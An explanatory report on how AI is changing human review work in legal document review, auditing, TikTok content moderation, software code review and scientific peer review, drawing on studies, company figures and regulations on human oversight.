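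Firms' hiring plans fit the theory better than their hiring so far does. SurePoint cites a Citi survey in which 86 per cent of large firms planned to employ more associates by 2027, but only 35 per cent planned to take on more first-year lawyers. Two-thirds expected the number of junior lawyers working under each senior one to change significantly by 2035. These forecasts may be wrong, but they are what one would expect if AI were about to take over beginners' work.

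It may take several years for hiring figures to show clearly how AI affects graduate jobs, because firms now recruit so far ahead. In the 2025 recruiting cycle, they made 85 per cent of their offers for the following summer before July, up from 34 per cent a year earlier, and many begin recruiting in October of a student's first year. A student recruited in autumn 2026 will normally graduate in 2029, so the effect of today's tools on graduate jobs should appear mainly in the classes of 2028 and 2029.

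### The temporary reviewers

Contract reviewers have the most to lose, because first-level review is often their whole job, but neither SurePoint nor NALP includes them in these figures. The closest category is NALP's count of "other" experienced hires, which rose by 13 per cent in 2025. It combines senior specialists with staff attorneys, who are permanent lawyers outside the partnership track and often do review work, so it is a poor measure of hiring in either group.

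The tests give a rough idea of how many reviewers a firm could do without. If the tool performed on Everlaw's case of 150,000 documents as it did in Redgrave's subpoena case, people would read the 6 per cent of documents it couldn't process and the 23 per cent of the rest that it marked as borderline, or about 41,000. At 60 an hour, that would take 690 hours, so seven reviewers instead of 24 could finish in three weeks. The borderline share will differ from case to case, but the saving is close to that for the Mallinckrodt documents, where the hours fell to about a quarter even with people checking everything the tool flagged.

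If each document takes a quarter of the labour, firms need four times as many documents to keep the same number of reviewers in work, and cheaper review is unlikely to increase the volume that much. Reviewers who only check first-level relevance will probably lose most of that work wherever firms fully adopt these tools.

It is much less clear how far this has already happened. Tredennick says the unnamed review provider's volumes halved in a year, but that is a single anecdote, and he sells the alternative. Firms may also have adopted the tools slowly because they are unsure what courts will accept. Job losses among contract reviewers rarely make the news, because a firm just books fewer people for its next case, for example seven instead of 24. To measure the change, researchers would need the hours that staffing agencies and review companies billed before and after their clients adopted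 AI.

### Who keeps the saving under hourly billing?

In a 2025 Association of Corporate Counsel survey, 52 per cent of American respondents in corporate legal departments were using generative AI, more than double the 2024 figure, according to the Journal of Technology Law & Policy. Yet few of the law firms that companies hire have passed their own savings from AI on to clients. One likely reason is hourly billing, since firms earn less when the work takes fewer hours.

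In a hypothetical review that takes 1,000 hours, a firm pays an agency $50 an hour for contract reviewers and charges its client $80 an hour. With a generative tool, a senior lawyer spends 20 hours on the same review, which costs the firm $250 an hour and the client $600 an hour. The firm also pays $20,000 for the software and charges the client the same amount.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Firm keeps | Reviewers and agency receive |
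|---|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers, by the hour | $80,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| AI, by the hour | $32,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| AI, for a fixed fee of $55,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

If the firm bills by the hour, the client gets the whole benefit and the firm loses $23,000, so the firm has a reason to keep using people until the client objects, or to raise its hourly rates. With a fixed fee of $55,000, the firm earns as much as before and the client still saves $25,000. If the firm could keep the fixed fee at $80,000, it would get the entire saving. The reviewers and their agency lose $50,000 under either billing method.

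Some clients hire a review company directly, which leaves the law firm with no mark-up to protect. These clients can insist on AI themselves, so their contract reviewers are likely to lose work sooner than those hired through law firms.

Hourly billing gives permanent junior lawyers more protection. A firm pays their salaries whether or not it has work for them, so if AI does work they could have billed, the firm loses income and at first saves nothing. It gains only if it finds them other work to bill or hires fewer graduates in later years.

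## What has happened to auditors and content moderators?

Only a licensed auditor can sign the opinion on a listed company's accounts, and investors may sue the auditor's firm if the accounts are wrong. Content moderators need no licence and don't sign their decisions. If licences and liability protect reviewers' jobs, AI should have reduced the number of moderators more than the number of auditors, and so far it seems to have done so. TikTok had 41 per cent fewer moderators for the European Union in early 2026 than in October 2024, whereas American audit firms kept growing through the 2010s as they adopted AI. But employers can also spend far more on an audit than on reviewing a video, and this may matter more than the licence.

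### From samples to whole ledgers

A large company may record millions of sales, payments and adjustments in its ledger each year. Auditors can't check them all by hand, so they compare a sample with invoices, contracts and bank records. Software can examine every entry and flag the odd ones, such as an invoice that matches no order. People then investigate the flagged entries, which makes this a form of triage.

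Using software to check the whole ledger doesn't necessarily save work. Suppose auditors used to test 200 entries out of a million. If the software flags one in a thousand, they have 1,000 to investigate, five times as many. Checking every entry saves labour only if the software also resolves most of the flags, or if its results let auditors drop other tests. The accounting firm PKF Antares argues in *Where AI Fits in the Audit Lifecycle* (2026) that audits are short of judgement and accountability, not data. The firm has an interest in making that argument, but somebody does have to decide whether each odd entry matters.

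### Audit firms that invested in AI

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to follow 36 large American audit firms from 2010 to 2019. They measured each firm's AI investment by the share of its employees who worked on AI, which was only 0.37 per cent across the firms in 2019. The technology was machine learning for tasks such as detecting anomalies and fraud, and predates today's generative tools.

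One study reports the effects of a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the firms' investments varied) in the share of AI workers over three years. The chance that a client later had to correct its published accounts fell by 5.0 per cent, which suggests better audits. Fees fell by 2.1 per cent after three years. The number of accounting employees fell by 3.6 per cent after three years and 7.1 per cent after four. The reduction was among junior staff, whose numbers fell by 5.7 per cent after three years and 11.8 per cent after four. The numbers of managers and partners did not change significantly.

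These percentages compare firms that invested more with firms that invested less, so they don't mean that the profession shrank. Total employment at the 36 firms doubled over the decade, and the number of accounting employees rose by about 85 per cent, from roughly 54,000 to 99,000, though some of that growth may come from more people putting their résumés online. A firm could therefore have ended up with fewer juniors than its rivals without dismissing anyone. A shift towards consulting could also produce this pattern, if the firms that made it hired AI specialists while hiring fewer accountants. Consultants rose from 20 to 28 per cent of all employees.

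The delay of several years makes AI a more plausible cause. Fedyk and colleagues interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest firms, who said they used AI mainly to improve quality and that efficiency gains came years later. The partners also agreed that AI mostly removed lower-level tasks.

Cheaper audits are unlikely to create enough work to replace those tasks. A listed company needs one audit a year whatever the price, so demand probably hardly depends on price. The number of audits in the sample fell by 6 per cent over the decade, while total fees rose by 40 per cent.

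### Accountants using generative AI

In *Human + AI in Accounting*, an early study of generative AI, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI provided 55 per cent more client support each week and moved about 8.5 per cent of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were 12 per cent more detailed.

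CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie's conclusion that generative AI can augment accounting "without displacing the professionals who perform it". But their main results concern tasks and output, not the number of people employed. If each accountant can support 55 per cent more clients, a firm with a fixed number of clients would need about 35 per cent fewer accountants.

The true effect of AI is probably smaller than 55 per cent. Freeing 8.5 per cent of the week leaves time for only about 9 per cent more work, so most of the difference must come from something else. AI may have speeded up other tasks too, or busier accountants may have been keener to adopt it. Choi and Xie recognise the problem that firms chose whether to use AI, and they planned a controlled experiment on about 300 accountants. The survey has a similar weakness, because nearly everyone surveyed already used the partner company's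 software, as the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes.

According to Stanford's business school, where Choi works, the study also found that senior accountants stepped in when the software reported low confidence, while juniors were more likely to accept doubtful results and gained less from the tool. This gives firms another reason to prefer experienced staff. But the software mainly helped people keep accounts, which is mostly execution, so the results may not carry over to auditors, who evaluate accounts that others have prepared.

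### Why are the largest firms hiring fewer graduates?

The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have been cutting back. PwC's British firm planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs, according to *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (Mousicos, 2025). The head of PwC's American firm said in August 2026 that it was hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). KPMG and Deloitte were so keen to reduce staff that they offered redundancy terms above the legal minimum, according to *Revealed* (Ward-Brennan, 2026).

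AI is only one possible cause. *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) blames weak demand after a pandemic "sugar rush" of work gave the firms false hope of double-digit growth. If so, they would have had too many staff even without AI. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the chief executive of PwC UK expects the hiring of young people in professional services to "push back up". A recovery would fit a temporary slump better than permanent replacement by software, though PwC recruits graduates and so has reason to sound encouraging. Offshoring is another possible cause, since a firm that moves routine testing to a cheaper country also needs fewer graduates at home.

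Junior headcounts by country and type of work would help separate these causes. Weak demand should hit consulting much harder than audit, because clients can postpone a consulting project but not an audit. Offshoring should add junior posts abroad as they disappear at home. If AI is responsible, the junior hours in each audit should fall in every country. Audit fees are a less reliable guide, partly because they may also depend on the client's own use of AI. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, by Park, Wu and colleagues, examines whether they do. For now, weak demand explains the timing of the cuts at least as well as AI does.

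### How TikTok removes videos

When someone uploads a video to TikTok, software scans it and removes it if it clearly breaks the rules. Human moderators review less certain cases and videos that users report. The person who posted a removed video can appeal, and TikTok restores it if a further review finds the removal was wrong. In the European Union, users can also take a dispute to an independent body.

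Software makes most removals alone, which is replacement in the strict sense. TikTok publishes the totals every quarter. The totals below come from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and the news site Khusoko. They combine all kinds of automated detection, so they don't show how much of the work generative models do.

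| Quarter | Videos removed | Automated share | Other removals | Share later restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 25 million | 3.9% |
| October–December 2025 | 175 million | 87% | 23 million | 4.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 184 million | 97% | 6 million | 4.8% |

In October 2024, TikTok put the automated share of removals at 80 per cent, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024). The later rise from 87 to 97 per cent in three months means that the share of removals left to people fell by about three-quarters, though this could partly reflect a new way of counting. The totals also leave out videos that moderators watched and decided to keep, so human work may have fallen by less.

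### The moderators' jobs

In July 2025 TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin, including 150 in trust and safety, the department that moderates content. AI or outside contractors would take over the work, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025). The union ver.di organised strikes and said in a statement that working conditions at the contractors were much worse (The Left Berlin, *TikTok refuses to take responsibility*, 2025).

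A month later TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk. It said it would concentrate the work in fewer places and use more AI, and it told MPs that AI, "third parties and specialist teams" would make moderation faster and more effective, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The TUC (2025), the federation of British trade unions, said that TikTok was replacing skilled staff with unproven AI and badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. It also accused the company of union-busting because the announcement came eight days before the moderators were due to vote on union recognition. Two moderators have since sent TikTok a legal letter, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*.

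The cuts continued in 2026. TikTok planned to create 320 posts in Dublin but still end up with about 300 fewer workers, which implies that it was closing about 620 posts (*TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, The Irish Times, 2026). In the United States, it cut 250 jobs and decided to close its Nashville office (*TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis*, Begeek, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that cuts by TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, as the companies turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

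The companies' explanations make it hard to say how many of these jobs AI replaced. When TikTok cut trust and safety staff in Asia and Europe in July 2026, it said it was centralising work in its main hubs and did not attribute the cuts to AI (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). The unions blame both software and cheaper labour.

The best overall count comes from TikTok's reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Drecksler (2026) reports that 3,738 moderators covered the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If the count includes contractors abroad who handle European posts, moving the work can't explain the fall, and AI is the most likely cause. If the count excludes them, moving the work could explain much of the fall. The fall had paused by early 2026, when TikTok had 64 more moderators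 than in the previous six months, but the Dublin cuts came later.

A shortage of work doesn't explain the cuts. TikTok (2026) told MPs in a letter that it removed 0.7 per cent of published videos in the last quarter of 2024 and 0.5 per cent a year later. Allowing for rounding, those shares and the number of removals imply that uploads grew by at least a third. It isn't clear that TikTok spent less on safety either. It expected to spend $2 billion in 2024 and says it spent $2 billion in 2025, so money saved on moderators may have gone into software, contractors or handling the extra volume.

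### Did the software make more mistakes?

Moderators can remove a harmless video or leave a harmful one up. TikTok's figures are more informative about wrongful removals. The share of removed videos that it later restored rose from 3.9 per cent before the London cuts to 4.8 per cent afterwards. The increase is small and could be because more people appealed. The true rate of wrongful removal may be higher, because many people never appeal.

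TikTok also reported that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If that rate held in the first half of 2026, when software removed about 98 million items there, more than 2 million of those removals were mistakes.

Evidence about harmful videos left online is much weaker. TikTok says in its letter that 93 per cent of the misinformation videos it removed in late 2025 were taken down before anyone had seen them, up from 80.1 per cent a year earlier. This is a gain in speed, but the figures cover only misinformation, and only the videos TikTok caught. The share of videos removed fell from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent, which could mean that people broke the rules less often or that TikTok missed more.

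Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms, examined cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it overturned the platform's decision in 83 per cent of the TikTok cases and 61 per cent of the Facebook cases, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Users bring only the decisions they disagree with, so these are not overall error rates, and they don't show whether TikTok's moderation got worse after it cut staff.

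MPs complained that TikTok never shared the data or risk assessment behind its claim that AI would make users safer. Better evidence may follow, because Meta, X and TikTok have lost a court challenge to the British regulator Ofcom's demands for moderation data (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

### Does the licence explain the difference?

A licensing requirement protects the job of the person who signs off on the work more than the jobs of the people who prepare it. An audit needs a partner's signature no matter how few juniors test the entries, which fits Fedyk and colleagues' finding that only the number of junior staff fell. Similarly, iKang cut 60 per cent of its radiologists even though a radiologist still read every scan.

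Far more money is available for each audit than for each moderated video. In 2019 the audits in Fedyk and colleagues' sample cost about $4 million each on average. TikTok's figures imply roughly 120 billion uploads in 2025, so its $2 billion safety budget came to less than two cents a video. No platform could pay people to watch everything at that price, with or without a licensing rule. Software had to do the first pass, and each improvement to the software removed some of the remaining human work.

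Mistakes also harm the two kinds of employer to different degrees. An audit firm may face lawsuits and an investigation years after it signs. TikTok can restore a wrongly removed video within days, and most of the harm falls on the person who posted it. A harmful video that stays up can do serious damage, but mainly to users, unless a regulator fines the company.

Appeals also quickly show TikTok which of its removals were mistakes, in millions of cases, and it can use the results to adjust the software. Auditors, by contrast, learn about their mistakes slowly, from the few clients that correct their accounts. This difference helps explain why TikTok was willing to let software remove videos on its own. But it is a poor reason to cut the people who find what the software misses, because TikTok has published much less about those errors.

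Audit and moderation differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. But the iKang case suggests that having a licensed reviewer is not enough to prevent large cuts, and the tiny budget per video would have pushed TikTok towards automation under almost any rules.

Automating moderation also creates some work for auditors, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits. KPMG reviewed these audits and found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation, including how platforms handle users' complaints, than on any other group of duties.

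## Does AI create more work to review than it removes?

In radiology, law and audit, the scans, documents and accounts under review exist whether or not anyone uses AI. In software and science, AI also produces much of what reviewers have to check. A tool that makes code or papers easier to write adds to the reviewers' queue, even if another tool helps them get through it. At the software companies with the best data, the queue has grown faster than the number of reviewers. Those companies have coped mainly by shifting some of the checking from people to software.

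### How extra output lowers the checked share

Gan gives a formula for the share of outputs that an organisation can check:

*min{1, m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κG)}*

*G* is the number of outputs that arrive for checking, such as code changes or papers. *V* is the human part of verification capacity, such as the hours reviewers have available, and κ (kappa) is the human time needed to check each output. *m* is the share of checking that machines can do however many outputs arrive. The "min" caps the result at 1, which means everything is checked.

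Suppose *m* is 0.2 and reviewers have half the hours they need. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If AI then doubles the number of outputs and reviewers' hours stay the same, they have a quarter of the hours they need, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4.

If there were 100 outputs at the start, the number checked rises from 60 to 80, because automatic checks increase in proportion to output. The number left unchecked rises from 40 to 120. The reviewers are no busier, since they were already working all their available hours.

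The effect vanishes if *m* is 1, because machines then do all the checking, or if reviewers have enough spare hours to cover the extra outputs. Otherwise an organisation can hire reviewers, which raises *V*, or give them tools that lower κ. If AI doubles the number of outputs but halves the time each check takes, the share stays at 0.6 and the organisation doesn't need to hire anyone. So AI creates more review work than it removes if it increases output faster than it reduces the time per check.

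The formula doesn't measure how good each check is. A reviewer can also lower κ by reading less carefully, and the checked share will look just as high.

### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that output will outrun checking. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

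*cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience*

Some work is much more expensive to verify because its errors take longer to appear. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may show up only after years. More experienced experts spot errors sooner but also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience checks work in half the time but earns three times the wage, each check costs one and a half times as much. Catalini and colleagues expect that AI will be able to do a growing range of tasks cheaply that people can't afford to verify, and that many firms will use AI for those tasks anyway.

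The premise that checking stays expensive is partly a matter of definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable. A unit test, which is a small program that tests whether a piece of code gives the right answer, is one example. The checks that still count as verification are then bound to be expensive. But however the check is classified, a reviewer has less to do once a test catches errors that the reviewer used to catch.

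They also accept that some results are easy to check. People can confirm a mathematical proof, for instance, without working out how the AI found it. Human checking time can also fall. In the FactReview experiment, a report from an AI system cut the time people took to review a scientific paper by about three-quarters.

Their best reply is that using AI to check other AI could make checking take almost as little effort as producing, but with a risk. If the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that produced the work, both will miss the same errors and everyone will be more confident than they should be. This objection is serious, but it concerns reliability rather than effort. Their model also assumes that the two tools' errors overlap strongly, which researchers would have to measure for each pair.

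A weaker version of the argument seems more plausible. Checking may get cheaper, but producing may get cheaper faster.

### More code than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads, comments on and approves before it merges into the main code. Few people review code full-time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the typical one spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

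The most detailed study of how AI changes this work, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 3.1 |
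| Developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. By these figures, the number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, which may mean that the changes were fine or that nobody looked closely.

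So AI created more work for human reviewers at this company than it removed, even though AI reviewed most of the code. The work would have grown much more if the company had kept its old standard of review.

The lower standard did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its output probably grew more than it would at most firms.

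Meta has had a similar increase. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change written by a person more than doubled in length in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, mostly because of AI agents. Together, those figures imply about three times as much code per developer. Reviewers would have had to cut their time per line by two-thirds to keep their workload from growing. Instead, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

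The most extreme figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to The Decoder, its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's products, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

With eight times as much code to review, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read it at the same pace, so the old way of reviewing is no longer possible. By the middle of 2026, human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

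Much of the extra code may never reach users. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. With autonomous agents, commits (saved changes) rose by 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, so each release took about twice as many commits as before. Slow review could explain this gap, but so could smaller commits or users not wanting new versions more often.

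None of these studies counts jobs in code review, because it is rarely a separate job. The same people write and review code, so a company can shift their hours from writing to reviewing instead of hiring more reviewers. If a developer's reviewing doubles from 8 hours a week to 16, the extra 8 hours come out of writing, much of which AI now does.

### Who does the extra reviewing?

In open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes, the extra load falls on maintainers, the experienced developers who decide what to accept. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released an early version of its coding assistant, Copilot, in 2021. It compared projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in unsupported languages.

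After Copilot's introduction, less active contributors submitted 17.7 per cent more pull requests. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code, and their own commits fell by 19 per cent. The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Unless each review also got longer, it would explain it only if reviewing had already taken these developers about three times as long as coding. Submissions did need slightly more rework than before, which may have lengthened reviews. The percentages are a poor guide to the current load, because Copilot in 2021 was a far weaker tool than today's agents.

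More recent evidence suggests that maintainers still have this problem, though its severity varies. The open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026, after a surge of poor AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, 60.7 per cent said that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem, but only 25.9 per cent called it a major one.

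### What have AI code reviewers done to the load?

An AI reviewer can attract more submissions, even though it should shorten the queue. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer, introduced in February 2025, with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each.

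Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the level in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when the AI had reviewed them, but those from bots merged more slowly. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update outdated components, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7 per cent of pull requests. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AI reviewers handle AI-written code. The maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period.

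Newman and colleagues also found that developers at their company who used AI review were no less likely to struggle with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation, and it could hide a benefit if the most overloaded developers were the most eager to try the tool. AI did seem to change what people looked for. Of the developers asked, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 56 per cent said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. One of the remedies developers found most useful was to make authors do more checking before they submit, which moves work from reviewers to authors without removing it.

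Meta has gone further and removed people from some reviews. Its system, RADAR, first scores each code change for the risk that it will cause a failure in a live service. A language model then reads the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it is safe, and the change must pass automatic tests. By May 2026 RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Only the safest 5 per cent of changes written by people normally qualify, but the limit rises to the safest 50 per cent for approved AI tools that do routine work such as deleting unused code.

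Changes that went through RADAR caused live failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR takes on the safest changes, so these figures don't show that the AI reviews better than people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10 per cent of changes that the model scores as riskiest include 60 per cent of those that cause failures. The other 90 per cent would then fail at less than half the average rate even if nobody reviewed them.

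RADAR is still the clearest case of AI removing review work, at up to 25,000 changes a day. In Gan's formula, it raises *m*. But low-risk changes are probably the quickest for a person to review, so removing them saves less time than removing the same number of average changes, as with the normal mammograms in the German screening study.

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges. According to a passage quoted on the blog skybrian-links, the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so the tool adds something, but it would still have missed the rest, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

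### More papers, and the people who judge them

Scientific journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge each paper, usually without pay. Gan examines the records of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which reviewed 1,565 submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews grew even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859. Since 2021, papers have received about four reviews each.

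ICLR kept pace partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author registered to review. Each new paper therefore brings a reviewer, so *V* grows with *G* and the checked share does not have to fall. If those authors were the only reviewers, each would have to write about four reviews.

The reviews may have become less thorough. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though that is still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their judgements, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.77 in 2019 to 3.62 in 2026. AI can't explain most of this drop, because confidence had already fallen to 3.63 at the 2023 conference, whose reviewers finished their first reports before ChatGPT came out. Rapid growth, which brings in less experienced reviewers, is a more likely cause.

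Gan also tested whether review scores had held up better for papers that a machine could check. About half of the submissions report benchmark results, which someone could in principle verify by rerunning the code. About 12 per cent rest on mathematical proofs, which a reader has to judge. Review scores predicted citations less well at the 2024 and 2025 conferences than at those of 2019–2023, and the decline was about the same for both kinds of paper. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, which may account for the overall decline. The lack of a difference between the two kinds makes sense because ICLR's reviewers read both and don't rerun the code, so the option of checking results automatically doesn't reduce their work.

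### Can AI take over some of the peer review?

*A Large-Scale Randomized Study of Large Language Model Feedback in Peer Review* (Thakkar et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of AI feedback at ICLR in 2025. The system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and suggested improvements where a comment was vague, mistaken or rude. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, lengthening them by an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones more informative. This is good evidence that AI can improve reviews, but the improvement required extra work from reviewers.

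AI that writes the whole review could save more time. AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 23,000 submissions for 2026 and produced AI reviews within a day, according to Xu and colleagues. The trial showed that AI can review at that scale, but because the AI reviews supplemented human ones, it did not test whether a conference could manage with fewer people.

Replacing human reviewers with AI would create other problems. Baumann and colleagues (2026), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that AI reviewers agree with one another more than human reviewers do, so a second AI review adds less than a second human one. Authors could also raise their scores by having AI superficially reword their papers. A conference that relied on AI scores would need people to check for this, which would use up some of the time it had saved.

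Even if AI cut reviewers' hours, few people would lose a job, because most peer reviewers are volunteers. ICLR's sixteenfold increase in reviews likewise added work without adding jobs. The universities that pay these researchers lose time the researchers could have spent on teaching or their own research.

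## Why are human reviewers kept, and does their check still add anything?

Meta lets software merge its safest code changes with no human reviewer, but most employers still have a person check or sign what AI produces. They may keep the person to make the result more accurate, because a law or a payer requires it, or because somebody has to answer for mistakes. These reasons justify very different numbers of staff. More hours of checking may prevent more errors if people catch what the software misses, but one person can sign off on a great many cases if the employer only needs a signature.

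### What do the rules require?

Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that European guidelines recommend double reading of screening mammograms, and that no specific guideline covers AI as an independent reader. Screening programmes can depart from the advice on double reading. The European Society of Breast Imaging treats AI as an optional aid. Its recommendations, by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, allow radiologists to overrule the software without explaining why in the report. Under them, AI could also at least partly replace one of the two readers, if the programme keeps monitoring recalls, biopsies and cancers found.

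In the United States, separate rules on software use and payment keep physicians reading scans. According to Works in Progress, the FDA clears most imaging software as an aid, so a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report. The FDA can also clear software to work alone, but the maker must show that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease, is one of the few products cleared this way. Even if the FDA cleared similar software for X-rays, Medicare and Medicaid would pay only for scans with a physician's final reading.

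Payment rules can outlast the evidence for them, so a rule that funds human readings could remain long after the readings have stopped helping. This happened with an early kind of detection software. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but did not detect more cancer. Medicare did not end the extra payment until 2018.

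Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to examine every case, except in remote biometric identification (such as picking out a face in a crowd), where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act, passed in 2024, was to cover them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028.

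American lawyers have a professional duty to supervise their staff and the tools they use. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread them all. In federal lawsuits, a lawyer must also sign each response to a disclosure request after a "reasonable inquiry", but one signature can cover a million documents.

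California comes closest to requiring a human decision in each case. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's clinical history. Insurers may still let software approve care, and the law sets no minimum time that a reviewer must spend on a case before refusing care.

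None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a minimum number of reviewers, so an employer can comply and still give each reviewer more cases.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Works in Progress. Some insurers cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, because they worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. The insurer Berkley calls its version of this clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

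Hospitals could lose this reason for keeping a reviewer even if the software didn't improve. The company behind IDx-DR carries its own liability insurance and compensates clinics for the software's errors if they used it as the FDA approved. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a study of AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, concludes that full automation would require the AI to take over "full responsibility" for the assessment. People can sue a program's maker, though not the program itself, so a hospital might compare the price of a maker's guarantee with the cost of a radiologist's time.

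### The experiment with 227 radiologists

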